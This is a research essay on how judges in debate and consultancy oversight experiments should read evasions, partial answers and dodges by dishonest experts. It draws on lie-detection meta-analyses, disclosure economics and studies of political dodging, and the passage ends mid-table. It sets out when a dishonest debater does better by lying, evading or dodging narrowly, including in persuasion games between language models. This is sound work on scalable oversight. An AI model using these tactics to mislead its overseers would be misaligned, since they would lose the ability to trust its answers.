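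In laboratory tasks, people take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues pooled 114 studies in *Lying Takes Time* (2017) and found a difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.05), even after correcting for publication bias. If response times follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen lie would be slower than a randomly chosen truth about 77% of the time.

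Some of the reasons lying slows people down should apply to debaters. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) asked people to name the colour of a square or lie about it. Lying slowed people down more when they had several possible lies to choose from, and more when the experimenters told them to lie than when they chose to. A dishonest debater is assigned the wrong answer and has many possible lies to choose from.

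But in the studies that Suchotzki and colleagues pooled, people answered simple questions immediately on a computer, and the experimenters averaged many replies. In speech the difference is much smaller. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites Sporer and Schwandt's meta-analysis of 41 studies, in which the difference was d = 0.18. On the same bell-curve assumption, a lie would be slower than a truthful answer only about 55% of the time. The time a debater takes to write 750 characters, possibly between classes, is even less comparable to a reaction time measured on a computer.

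A debater who knew that the judge was timing the answers could also adapt. In a separate analysis of 17 studies, *Lying Takes Time* found that people can use countermeasures to defeat response-time tests.

Even so, listeners put a lot of weight on delay. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports fourteen experiments with 7,565 people. In one, participants heard recordings of people answering a question, with silences of different lengths inserted before the reply but the same words and tone. On a seven-point scale of sincerity, ratings fell by 0.4 after a two-second pause and by 0.8 after a five-second pause. A ten-second pause made little further difference.

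In another experiment, participants watched police interrogations in which an actor denied stealing money. They judged the actor guilty 40% of the time when the denial was immediate and 73% of the time when it came after five seconds. Because the suspects were actors, this shows how people react to a delay but not whether that reaction is accurate. A five-second pause before a plain "no" may be stronger evidence than the small differences in the speech studies, but the reaction is still very large for a cue that is usually weak.

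Ziano and Wang found that people made allowances when a delay had an innocent explanation. A man who took ten seconds to deny stealing candy earlier that day seemed much less sincere than one who answered immediately. When the alleged theft was ten years old, the difference was small and not statistically significant, presumably because the slower man might have been trying to remember. A debate judge could make the same allowance for a debater searching a long story for the right passage.

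Telling people to ignore the delay reduced its effect but didn't remove it. Without that instruction, they found slow suspects guilty 75% of the time and fast ones 31%. With it, the figures were 60% and 35%. (The paper's text gives 41% for the last figure, but its counts for the two actors come to 35%.) So asking debate judges to disregard slow replies would probably have left some of the bias.

Hiding the times was reasonable, since it protected honest debaters who were slow because they were careful. It relied on having two speeches to release together, which a consultancy doesn't have. It also didn't hide when a debater failed to answer in one round and promised to answer in the next.

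## What should a judge infer from a non-answer?

Debate judges can see when a reply doesn't answer the question, though not how long the debater took to write it. What they should infer from a non-answer depends on how often honest debaters give them too. If honest and dishonest debaters evade equally often, an evasion is no evidence of whether a debater is honest.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to use with odds, where 2 to 1 means a probability of two thirds:

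odds of dishonesty after an evasion = odds before × (chance that a dishonest debater evades ÷ chance that an honest debater evades)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the judge should ignore the evasion. The further it rises above 1, the more the evasion counts against the debater.

### A worked example

Suppose that dishonest debaters evade 60% of questions and honest debaters evade 30% (both rates are invented), and that the judge starts at even odds. The likelihood ratio is 2, so after one evasion the judge should be 67% confident that the debater is dishonest. A direct answer is also evidence, because honest debaters give one 70% of the time and dishonest debaters 40%. After one direct answer, the probability that the debater is dishonest drops from 50% to 36%, before the judge considers whether the answer is any good.

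In a debate, the judge can put the same question to both sides. Say debater A evades it and debater B answers. If A is the dishonest one, the chance of this happening was 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If A is the honest one, it was 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The odds against A are therefore 3.5 to 1, or 78%. If both debaters evade, the chance was 0.18 whichever of them is dishonest, so the judge has learned nothing about who to believe. (This treats the two replies as independent, which is reasonable if neither debater sees the other's reply before writing.)

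The result is very sensitive to how often honest debaters evade. They might evade far more than 30% of questions if quote limits are tight and the judge asks several things at once. The last column shows the result if they evade 55%.

| What the judge sees | Chance that A is dishonest, if honest debaters evade 30% | The same, if honest debaters evade 55% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only A is asked, and A evades | 67% | 52% |
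| Only A is asked, and A answers | 36% | 47% |
| Both are asked; A evades and B answers | 78% | 55% |
| Both are asked; both evade or both answer | 50% | 50% |

The scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used deducts 0.05 bits from the judge's score for each round. By comparison, if honest debaters evade 30% of questions, seeing whether a single debater answers removes an average of 0.07 bits of the judge's uncertainty, and seeing whether each of two debaters answers removes 0.13. If honest debaters evade 55%, the figures are only 0.002 and 0.004, so the judge should pay attention only to what the debaters write.

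The judge's prior confidence in the debater also matters. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that a debater is honest, and the debater then gives an evasive answer that is twice as likely to come from a dishonest debater as from an honest one. The judge should still be 67% sure that the debater is honest, which isn't enough to change the verdict.

Several evasions are stronger evidence than one, but often only slightly. Starting from even odds, three independent evasions with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would give odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But if the judge has asked the same question three times, an honest debater who had no answer the first time probably won't have one the third time, so the repeat evasions have a ratio close to 1.

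The ratio also varies between questions. In the invented story about the freighter, the honest debater wins by saying that the captain learned of the leak the night before the launch, so an honest debater might evade that question only 5% of the time. If dishonest debaters still evade it 60% of the time, the ratio is 12, and the judge should raise the probability that an evasive debater is dishonest to 92%.

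With other questions, evasion is a sign of honesty. Suppose the judge in the Pashkov debate had asked whether Pashkov ever told the Cubans that he favoured a disturbance near the United States. That remark is the best evidence for the wrong answer, so the dishonest debater would gladly reply. If honest debaters evaded the question half the time and dishonest ones 10% of the time, a debater who evaded it would have an 83% chance of being honest.

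An evasion is mainly evidence that the true answer would embarrass the debater. Honest debaters face embarrassing facts too, especially in an experiment that pairs the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Before counting an evasion against someone, a judge should work out which side a straight answer would have helped.

### Why silence should give the speaker away

Economists draw a much harsher inference from silence. Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that a seller can't mislead rational buyers by keeping quiet about a product.

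His example is a seller of boxes that hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box, the buyers know that the seller knows, and any label has to be true. Buyers should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three". A box labelled "at least six" must contain exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

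Buyers will come to assume that an unlabelled box is empty even if they start with a more generous guess. Suppose they first guess that it holds 50 apples, the average. Every seller with more than 50 will then add a label. The remaining unlabelled boxes hold about 25 apples on average, so once buyers notice this, sellers with more than 25 will add labels too. This continues until only the empty boxes are unlabelled. Economists call this unravelling.

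In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but can't misreport it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he conceals something only if buyers will then rate the product at least as highly as they would if they knew the truth. Buyers therefore never underrate a product. Since rational buyers also don't overrate products on average, they can't overrate any of them, and concealment gains the salesman nothing. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

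A debater can leave out a certified quote but can't fake one, as with the salesman's data. Suppose the debater who blames the freighter's stowaway is asked when the captain learned of the leak and who told him, and replies only, "The mechanic told him." An extremely sceptical judge would assume the time that is worst for that debater, which is before the launch, so leaving it out would help the debater no more than admitting it.

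Grossman also considers a seller who makes a claim but won't guarantee it, even though a guarantee would cost nothing. Buyers should treat that seller as having said nothing. A judge could likewise disregard quotations that a debater typed in without certifying them, provided the debater had room to do so.

The argument works only for information that is easy to convey and check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor whose work on ulcers a patient would need years of medical training to understand. The doctor could instead say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could verify it. Debates on technical subjects will often raise questions whose answers are this hard to convey or check, so a debater who can't fit the answer into 750 characters isn't necessarily hiding anything.

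Quote limits weaken the inference too. Milgrom's paper includes a similar case, in which the buyer can take in only a certain number of observations and the salesman reports the most favourable ones that fit. The buyer then assumes that whatever he left out is no better than the weakest thing he reported. Similarly, the safer conclusion for a debate judge is that the unquoted passages would have helped the debater no more than the quoted ones. The judge shouldn't assume the worst about every passage left out.

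A non-answer can hurt the debater who gives it. In the Pashkov debate, the judge asked for a passage and the dishonest debater quoted a joke about Siberia instead. The judge could have inferred that the passage was worth less to that debater than the joke, and the passage did include the damaging invoice. This inference is only a rough guide, because Milgrom's observations are independent of each other, unlike scenes in a story.

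### Speakers who may not know the answer

Milgrom points out that his main result holds only if the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." In practice, silence may just mean that the speaker has nothing to report.

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it wouldn't hurt the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast. Some silent managers have nothing to disclose, so investors can't assume the worst about every silent manager, and those with bad news can hide among them.

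The apples show how much difference this makes. Let u be the share of sellers who don't know what is in their boxes, and suppose every number of apples is equally likely. The unlabelled boxes now come from two groups: ignorant sellers, whose boxes hold 50 apples on average, and informed sellers with few apples. An informed seller adds a label only if the box holds more apples than buyers expect to find in an unlabelled one, and the cut-off works out at

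100 × √u / (1 + √u)

If no seller is ignorant, the cut-off is zero and every seller with any apples discloses the number, as before. If a quarter are ignorant, informed sellers with fewer than 33 apples keep quiet, and buyers value an unlabelled box as if it held 33. Even if only one seller in a hundred is ignorant, informed sellers with fewer than 9 apples do better by staying silent than by telling the truth.

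A debater can search the whole story, so ignorance is a poorer excuse than it would be for a manager, but the story may not contain the answer. Suppose a share u of the judge's questions have no answer in the story, and an honest debater says so for those questions and answers the rest, while a dishonest debater always claims that the story doesn't say. That claim is then 1/u times as likely to come from a dishonest debater as from an honest one. A judge who started at even odds should be 91% confident of dishonesty after hearing it if one question in ten has no answer, but only 67% confident if half have none. Judges therefore learn most from questions that the story almost certainly answers, and they risk punishing honest uncertainty when they ask others.

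An opponent who has read the same story can help the judge interpret a non-answer. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models investors who may find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the worse the news has to be before the firm withholds it. In a debate, the opponent can discredit the claim that "the story doesn't say" by pointing to the scene that contains the answer.

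Speaking up later can also reveal that a speaker knew something all along. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe managers who stay silent until investors learn of bad news from another source, and then release information showing that things aren't as bad as investors feared. The release shows that they had been withholding it. A debater does much the same when they claim that the story doesn't address some point, then quote a more flattering line from the same scene after the opponent quotes a damaging one. However, the debater may have found that line only because of the opponent's quote.

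Courts also limit what can be inferred from silence. In England and Wales, a jury in a criminal trial may hold it against defendants that they didn't tell the police about a fact they now rely on, but only if they could reasonably have been expected to mention it at the time. The jury can't convict on silence alone. In the United States, juries in criminal trials may not treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt, but civil courts can generally hold a party's refusal to answer against them.

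The English condition fits the Bayesian account well. If an innocent person might easily have kept quiet too, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and silence shouldn't count for much. The American criminal rule protects a right not to incriminate oneself, so it would apply even if silence were strong evidence. Debaters are there to inform the judge and need no such right, so the only good reason to excuse their silence is that it may mislead the judge.

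### Do listeners assume the worst?

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested experimentally whether people are as sceptical as the unravelling argument requires. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on the disclosure or its absence. Participants also stated their beliefs, so that the researchers could compare what people thought with what they did.

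Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, so silence was a bad sign. But many receivers weren't sceptical enough about it unless they got repeated feedback. Receivers generally acted in line with their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

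A debate judge should find it easier to be suspicious, because the rules require one debater to defend a wrong answer. But useful feedback is harder to get, because a judge who learns that a verdict was wrong still doesn't know which unanswered question would have changed it. To find out, someone has to check the transcript against the story.

A judge loses surprisingly little by being too trusting. In the worked example, a judge who moves to only 55% after an evasion, instead of 67%, loses about 0.04 points on average, which is less than the deduction for one round. The same leniency gains a dishonest debater 0.43 points, because the debater's score rises from log₂(0.33) to log₂(0.45). The judge can lose more by being too suspicious. A judge who moves to 67% when honest debaters evade 55% of questions loses about 0.06 points.

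Leniency also affects how much people disclose. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies' earnings guidance, models a market in which stock prices treat silence as better news than it is. Managers then face less pressure to disclose, so they disclose less. If dishonest debaters respond to lenient judges in the same way, they will evade more often. Each evasion would then be stronger evidence of dishonesty, but a lenient judge would still underrate it.

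### When does a lie beat an evasion?

If a judge treats every evasion as an admission, a debater gains nothing from silence but can still give a false answer and hope that nobody exposes it. Grossman and Milgrom both rule this out by assuming that nobody can lie.

Consider a dishonest debater who is deciding between the two. Let e be the judge's final credence in that debater's answer after an evasion, b the credence after a false reply that the judge believes, and c the credence after a false reply that someone exposes. Let x be the chance of exposure. Since a debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final credence in their answer, evading is better when

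log₂ e > (1 − x) log₂ b + x log₂ c

or, solving for x, when

x > log(b/e) / log(b/c)

Suppose that a successful lie leaves the judge at 70% for the debater's answer and an exposed lie leaves the judge at 5%.

| Judge's credence in the debater's answer after an evasion | Evading is better if the chance of exposure is above |
| --- | --- |
| 50% (the judge ignores the evasion) | 13% |
| 33% (as in the worked example, with one debater asked) | 28% |
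| 22% (as in the worked example, when the opponent answers) | 43% |
| 5% (the judge treats it like an exposed lie) | 100% |

Penalizing evasion more harshly makes lying more attractive, and a dishonest debater has no reason to evade if the judge treats evasion as badly as an exposed lie. Pushing the debater to lie instead of evading may help in a debate, where an opponent can expose the lie, but it may be disastrous in consultancy, where there is no opponent.

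The judge can also make lying less attractive by being harsher on lies. If an exposed lie left the judge at 1% instead of 5%, the threshold in the second row would fall from 28% to 17%.

An informed opponent mostly affects x, the chance that a lie is exposed. For example, a consultant's false denial might have a 5% chance of exposure, while the same denial in a debate might have a 60% chance because the opponent can quote the line that disproves it. With these invented figures, a dishonest consultant would do better to lie and a dishonest debater would do better to evade. Adding an informed opponent should therefore push dishonest experts from lying towards evasion.

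But the opponent also makes evasion hurt the debater more. If the opponent answers the question that the debater evaded, the judge's credence in the debater's answer falls to 22% instead of 33%, and the chance of exposure above which evading is better than lying rises from 28% to 43%. Evasion is still the better choice at a 60% chance of exposure, but not at 35%. So the prediction holds only if the opponent raises the chance of exposure enough to outweigh the extra harm from evading. That seems likely for questions a single quote can settle, and less likely when refuting the lie would require a long explanation.

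The judge also has to revise the likelihood ratio when debaters change tactics. If dishonest debaters lied less and evaded 90% of questions instead of 60%, while honest debaters still evaded 30%, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3. One evasion should then move a judge from 50% to 75% confidence that the debater is dishonest. Once judges adjusted, lying would become more attractive again. A likelihood ratio measured under one set of rules, or with one group of judges, may therefore be wrong for another.

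*Verification Required* (2026) varies some of the relevant conditions in persuasion games between language models. In one version, checking carries a small penalty but is unreliable, and disclosing key verifiable information carries a larger penalty for the sender, who therefore has more reason to leave things out. Another version favours the sender by allowing fewer checks and making them noisier or raising the penalty for using them. An informed opponent should have roughly the opposite effect, because someone who knows the text gives the judge an extra check.

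A direct test would be to ask dishonest experts the same questions with and without an opponent, and count their false answers and evasions. The story experiment by Michael and colleagues had both conditions, but its error analysis doesn't separate lies from evasions. The published transcripts include too few dishonest human consultants to make that comparison.

The debate about who owned an asteroid does fit the prediction. The dishonest debater made a flat denial in the opening speech, before seeing what the opponent would quote. The opponent then disproved the denial. When the judge asked for evidence of a purchase, the debater gave irrelevant quotes instead of inventing a purchase, which the opponent could have challenged.

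## Do listeners notice when a question is dodged?

Judges can learn from an evasion only if they notice it. An open refusal is hard to miss, but a dodge answers a different question from the one asked, and listeners may not check whether the answer fits the question.

Rogers and Norton (2011), in *The Artful Dodger*, tested whether listeners notice a dodged question by attaching the same answer to different questions. Three of their four studies used video excerpts from a mock political debate, and the other used audio.

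### One answer to three questions

In each excerpt, the first speaker answers a question about education. The second speaker gets a question about health care, the rising drug problem or, in one study, the War on Terror, but always gives the same answer of about 215 words on the cost of health care. A separate group rated the drug problem as more similar to health care than the War on Terror was (4.9 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), so the answer is a near dodge of the drug question and a distant dodge of the terrorism question.

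The script disguises the dodge fairly well. The speaker begins by saying he is glad to be asked, doesn't use the words "health care" until about two-thirds of the way through, and ends with his "main concern", a phrase that echoes the question. Still, when 48 people read the answer on its own, 94% matched it to health care rather than education, drugs or terrorism.

After each excerpt, listeners chose which of those four topics the second speaker's question had been about. Rogers and Norton counted a dodge as detected if the listener chose correctly.

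| Study and condition | Named the right question after a real answer | Named the right question after a near dodge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study 1 (333 people, video): no special instructions | 88% | 39% |
| Study 1: told to notice whether they liked the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Study 1: told to notice whether the speakers answered | about 89% (worked out from the overall figure) | 69% |
| Study 2 (243 people, audio) | 82% | 54% |
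| Study 3 (275 people, video) | 84% | 67% |
| Study 4 (288 people, video): question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
| Study 4: question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% |

Listeners noticed a dodge more often when the answer was far from the topic of the question. In Study 2, 70% remembered that the question had been about terrorism, and this was not significantly different from the 82% who named the right topic after an answer to the question asked.

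The near dodge worked in all four studies, but its success varied a lot. With the same videos and no special instructions, 39% of listeners named the drug question in Studies 1 and 4, but 67% did in Study 3. (The recall groups in Study 3 add up to 243 people, not 275, so the 67% may leave out some listeners.) All four studies used the same script, so they show that this dodge can work but don't measure how often dodges work in general.

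Some of the correct answers must have been guesses, because there were only four options. In Study 4, without the question on screen, 44% of those who heard the near dodge chose health care and 17% chose one of the two remaining topics. If those 17% were guessing, another 8% or 9% probably picked the drug question by luck. That would leave about 30% who remembered it.

### Remembering a question and noticing a dodge

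Rogers and Norton measured whether listeners remembered the question, which isn't quite the same as noticing that the speaker had avoided it. A listener could notice the dodge and then forget the question, or remember the question without ever comparing it with the answer.

The figures for real answers also overstate how well listeners remembered the question. A listener who had forgotten it could guess it from the answer, and that guess would be right after a real answer but wrong after a dodge. So the gap between 88% and 39% doesn't have to mean that the dodge made anyone forget. Many listeners may have forgotten the question in both cases, but only the dodge revealed it.

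This affects the two remedies as well. The listeners in Study 1 who had to watch for dodges also knew they would have to recall the questions later, so some of the rise from 39% to 69% may come from preparing for a memory test. In Study 4, viewers could easily remember a question that stayed on screen for the whole answer, even if they didn't notice that the answer didn't fit. Both remedies probably help people catch dodges, but these numbers may overstate how much.

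### Why the speaker got away with it

Rogers and Norton think listeners miss dodges because they have limited attention and automatically use some of it to work out whether they like and trust a speaker they have just met. Listeners also assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they expect the answer to be relevant unless it obviously isn't.

The main evidence is that listeners with no instructions did about as badly as those told to notice whether they liked the speakers. The difference between 39% and 25% wasn't statistically significant, but each group had only about 50 people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. If the instruction did make listeners do worse, those without it weren't giving all their attention to whether they liked the speakers. Rogers and Norton say the causal explanation needs more research.

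They also asked listeners in Studies 2 and 3 how much they trusted and liked the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed, on scales from 1 to 6. The averages were:

| Speaker's reply | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluent answer to the right question | 3.46 | 3.31 |
| Fluent near dodge | 3.28 | 3.24 |
| Fluent distant dodge | 2.75 | not used |
| Halting answer to the right question | not used | 2.78 |

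The halting answer used the same words as the fluent one, with added pauses, "um"s and "uh"s. Listeners preferred a fluent answer to the wrong question over a halting answer to the right one. They rated the halting speaker about as low as listeners in the other study rated the distant dodger. This puts honest people who need time to think at a disadvantage.

Rogers and Norton detected no harm to the speaker from the near dodge. A small harm is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in Study 2 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5 points.

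Among people who heard the distant dodge, those who remembered the actual question rated the speaker much lower (r = −0.49). Among those who heard the near dodge, the 54% who remembered the question rated him no lower than the rest did (r = 0.08). This second result doesn't fit the idea that the near dodger escaped punishment because nobody noticed. Perhaps these listeners remembered the question without noticing the dodge, or perhaps they noticed and didn't mind, because access to health care has some bearing on a drug problem. If they noticed and didn't mind, making people notice a near dodge won't necessarily make them hold it against the speaker.

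*Artful Dodging in the Courtroom* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) applied the pair's findings to witnesses, using the baseball player Barry Bonds as an example. When a lawyer asked whether his former trainer had ever injected him with a syringe, Bonds talked about growing up as the child of a celebrity. A jury convicted him of obstruction of justice, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2015. Charli Morris, a trial consultant, raised a related objection in a reply in *The Jury Expert*. She argued that questions about health care, drugs or terrorism are so broad that they invite dodging. She also said that lawyers call witnesses evasive for refusing to accept a loaded question, so whether something counts as a dodge is partly a matter of opinion.

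Questions in a story debate are usually narrower. If a debater is asked "When did the captain learn of the leak?", a reply that doesn't give a time is plainly incomplete.

### Partisans and accusations

*Politicians* (Fradera, 2017), a summary for the British Psychological Society, describes how communication researcher David Clementson tested dodges in news interviews. He made videos of a reporter questioning a politician of no obvious party. The politician was an actor, but participants thought he was real. In some versions, the politician answered every question. In others, he avoided one by changing the subject or saying "no comment".

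Both evasions made viewers trust him less, first among 200 American students and again among 200 older adults. The finding for changes of subject fits Rogers and Norton's results if the new subject was far enough from the question to resemble their distant dodge. Viewers who already trust a politician may also be less likely to spot a dodge. After further statistical analysis, Clementson thought that trust and noticing influenced each other.

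Party loyalty affected what viewers noticed. Those with strong Republican ties were less likely to notice the refusal, but committed Republicans and Democrats both spotted the change of subject more often than viewers with no party did.

In another of Clementson's experiments, which did give the politician a party, the 618 partisan viewers considered him more deceptive when he belonged to the opposing party, whether or not he had dodged a question. That sample excludes 406 people who failed a check on whether they had noticed the experimental conditions. If so many people missed a basic feature of the interview, ordinary viewers probably notice even less than the remaining participants did.

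A complaint about a dodge may help viewers notice it. Clayman points out that an interviewer who objects to an evasive answer also exposes the evasion to the audience. But the complaint may be false, particularly when it comes from a rival.

Clementson (2016) analysed 810 questions and answers from US presidential debates between 1996 and 2012. As Scientific American reported, candidates made 51 accusations of evasion, split almost evenly between the parties. The accused candidate had gone off topic in only about a third of these cases, and had at least mentioned the topic of the question in all of them. Clementson concluded that most of the accusations were unfair, and suggested that politicians seem so evasive partly because we believe what their opponents say about them.

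That conclusion goes too far, because a speaker can stay on topic and still not answer. The reply that the freighter captain had flown the route for twenty years is about the captain, but it dodges the question. Accused candidates rarely ignored the subject in Clementson's count, but they may still not have given the information they were asked for.

False accusations seem to work on viewers. *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* reports an experiment in which 209 people saw a journalist accuse a politician of deception, either truthfully or falsely. Their opinion of the politician depended on whether they thought the journalist had a motive to deceive. In a second experiment, with 259 people, rebutting a false accusation of evasion generally made no difference, except among viewers who thought the politician looked either very deceptive or not deceptive at all.

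Findings conflict on whether it matters who accuses a politician of evasion. In the conference paper *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*, Clementson and Xie (2020) showed 250 Democrats and Republicans a real interview from Fox News or CNN. The accusation raised suspicion and lowered trust regardless of whether it came from the viewers' own side. But in another conference paper, *Reaching across the aisle or feeding the base?*, Clementson and Fiore (2023) found that voters trusted a politician more when the accusation came from an interviewer on the other side. *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews*, an article from the University of Georgia's Grady College, describes a similar effect. The more hostile a Fox News interviewer seemed to viewers of either party, the more they trusted the Democrat being questioned.

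A debater has an obvious motive to accuse an opponent of dodging the question, so a judge might discount a fair complaint. Complaining too aggressively might also make the dodger more sympathetic.

### Refusing openly, or asking something back

Clementson's "no comment" result agrees with other research on refusals. In 2016, John, Barasz and Norton reported seven experiments on people who refuse to answer personal questions. Observers trusted them less, and preferred people who admitted to questionable behaviour to those who wouldn't say. The people deciding whether to answer didn't foresee this and often refused.

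A speaker can dodge a question by asking one in return. In 2020, Bitterly and Schweitzer reported eight experiments on awkward direct questions, such as whether someone has other offers. People who responded with a question kept the information private, as they would have by refusing to answer, but they were liked and trusted more than people who refused. A counter-question can look like curiosity, so the listener may not realize that the speaker is avoiding anything.

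The consultant who asked the judge to rephrase a question about Pashkov's intentions used much the same method. The method may work less well in a debate than in a negotiation, because a debater has little reason to need information from the judge. Refusing to answer may also hurt a debater more than it hurts someone who declines a personal question, because a debater whose job is to explain a story can't cite privacy as a reason.

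### What carries over to a debate judge

None of these experiments involved a judge like those in the story debates, who reads written replies from two rivals, has the question on the page and is scored for accuracy. Most of these differences should make dodges easier to notice, but researchers have tested only some of them, and mostly indirectly.

| How a debate differs | Likely effect on noticing | Closest test |
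| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge reads the replies | Raises it | Readers could identify the topic of Rogers and Norton's answer, but nobody compared readers with listeners |
| The question stays on the page | Raises it | Recall rose from 39% to 88% with the question on screen |
| The judge wrote the question | Probably raises it | None of these studies |
| An opponent can point out the dodge | Raises it, but adds false alarms | Journalists' accusations in interviews |
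| The judge's score depends on accuracy | Raises it if the judge checks each reply | Recall rose from 39% to 69% when listeners had to watch for dodges |
| The dodge stays within the same story | Lowers it | Recall was 54% for the near dodge and 70% for the distant one |

Reading a transcript helps by removing the hesitations that hurt a halting speaker, but it may leave much of what people use to judge honesty. In *Deception Detection in Politics* (Mattes, Popova and Evans, 2021), people watched politicians' speeches and decided who was lying. The amount of detail and the speaker's general demeanour explained when they were right or wrong far better than voice or body language did. Detail remains in a transcript, and a dishonest debater can give plenty of details that don't answer the question.

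The best-tested difference is that the question is visible on the page, but Rogers and Norton displayed one short question next to a spoken answer. A debate judge may have asked three things in a long message and has to scroll up to compare them with the reply, though having written the message should help. Rogers and Norton thought that direct contact with the speaker could make a dodge easier or harder to notice, since a questioner is more motivated to get an answer but a conversation also takes up attention.

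Unlike the viewers of a mock debate, judges who are scored for accuracy have a reason to check replies, but a score isn't an instruction to check. Judges also have to decide which debater to believe, which is close to the question about trust that Rogers and Norton think distracts listeners. Judges who keep asking themselves "Do I trust this person?" may notice dodges no better than television viewers do. They would probably do better if they asked "Did that answer my question?"

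In *Overcoming Deceptive Evasions in Earnings Calls*, Barcellos (2025) predicts that investors fail to detect dodges when managers take questions about their company's results, even though investors can lose money if they misjudge an answer. He argues that they do better when they are suspicious. By suspicion he means suspending judgement, looking for information on both sides and considering rival explanations.

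The result in the last row of the table favours a dishonest debater, who can dodge a question with a much smaller change of subject than from drugs to health care. If the judge asks why Pashkov sold the arms, the debater can quote a passage about how he sold them, which has the same characters, scene and weapons. By Rogers and Norton's reasoning, that should be harder to notice than any dodge they tested.

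Partial answers may be even harder to notice. If the reply about the leak is only "The mechanic told him", remembering the topic of the question wouldn't help, because the judge has to notice that the time is missing.

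## Are debate judges right to distrust evasive debaters?

How much a judge should hold a missing detail against a debater depends on how often honest and dishonest debaters leave things out. The story experiment doesn't report those rates, so the evidence has to come from research on lying and from how often judges were right when they disbelieved an expert. That evidence suggests that judges who questioned a single human consultant were too trusting. Their distrust was most useful when it was about something specific, such as the absence of a quotation that the debater should have wanted to show them.

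### How well evasiveness gives liars away

People are bad at spotting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies but also mistook 39% of the truths for lies. If a lie and a truth are equally likely beforehand, a listener's hunch that someone is lying should therefore raise the probability of a lie only from 50% to about 55% (a likelihood ratio of 47 ÷ 39, or about 1.2).

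*Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011) considers whether people fail to catch lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are no good signs to look for. The lack of good signs must be a large part of the reason, because meta-analyses, including one by DePaulo and colleagues from 2003, have found that liars and truth tellers behave almost alike. The 2011 paper calls the differences "minute at best".

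Of the cues to lying, missing detail is the closest to evasion and one of the better ones. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 analysis in which total detail was the best of the commonly studied verbal cues. Truth tellers gave more detail than liars by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.55). If the amounts follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen true account has more detail than a randomly chosen lie about 65% of the time. Someone who called every account below the best possible cut-off a lie would be right 61% of the time and would wrongly accuse 39% of truth tellers.

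Practitioners often tell Vrij and colleagues that they can't use this cue. Timothy Levine, a deception researcher, makes a similar complaint on his website. He accepts that liars give fewer details on average, but says that promising to make people better at detecting lies by teaching them cues is "false advertising". He also thinks that much of the research on cues reports patterns that nobody has tested on new data.

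Judges can have difficulty knowing how much detail to expect. An account can only seem thin compared with something else, ideally an honest account of the same events. Unlike a consultancy judge, a debate judge has a second account for comparison.

But the amount of detail is probably a weaker sign of honesty in the story experiment than in these studies. Both debaters can read the whole story and have the same character limit, so a dishonest debater can fill a speech with real quotations as easily as an honest one. The dishonest consultant in the Pashkov session gave plenty of detail, much of it about a surgeon. A judge therefore has to look for detail that answers the question.

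Honest debaters can also look dishonest for reasons unrelated to evasion. *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* found a strong correlation (r = 0.59) between how incompetent people seem and how often others think they are lying. An honest debater who writes a muddled speech may therefore lose the judge's trust. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* reports that people appear deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and the debaters in the story experiment were competing for places on a leaderboard.

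The same meta-analysis found that people tend to regard whoever they are interacting with as honest. This could matter a lot in consultancy, where the judge spends the whole session talking to one person, but less in debate, where the judge can't believe both sides.

All this research compares lies with truths, but a debater can evade a question without lying. The people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis also had to decide on the spot, whereas a debate judge can ask again and demand certified quotes. So the research gives judges a reason not to trust a general impression that someone is shifty, but it can't show how much weight they should give an unanswered question.

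### How often were judges right to disbelieve a consultant?

Consultancy is the simplest case because the judge only has to decide whether to believe one person. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges rightly disbelieved dishonest human consultants 60% of the time. Judges were right in 74% of all human consultancies, so if half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time.

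These judges did much better than the 54% in the lie-detection studies, though they had quotations to read and an average of four rounds to ask for more. But they believed the consultant in about 64% of sessions, although the consultant was right in only half. They were right about 83% of the time when they disbelieved the consultant, but only 69% when they believed.

The table compares them with judges of two AI systems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the 2025 experiment on claims about COVID-19, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the consultant. The last three columns are calculated from the reported results.

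| Consultant | Judge right, honest consultant | Judge right, dishonest consultant | Judge believed the consultant | Right when believing | Right when disbelieving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans, 2023 | about 88% | 60% | 64% | 69% | 83% |
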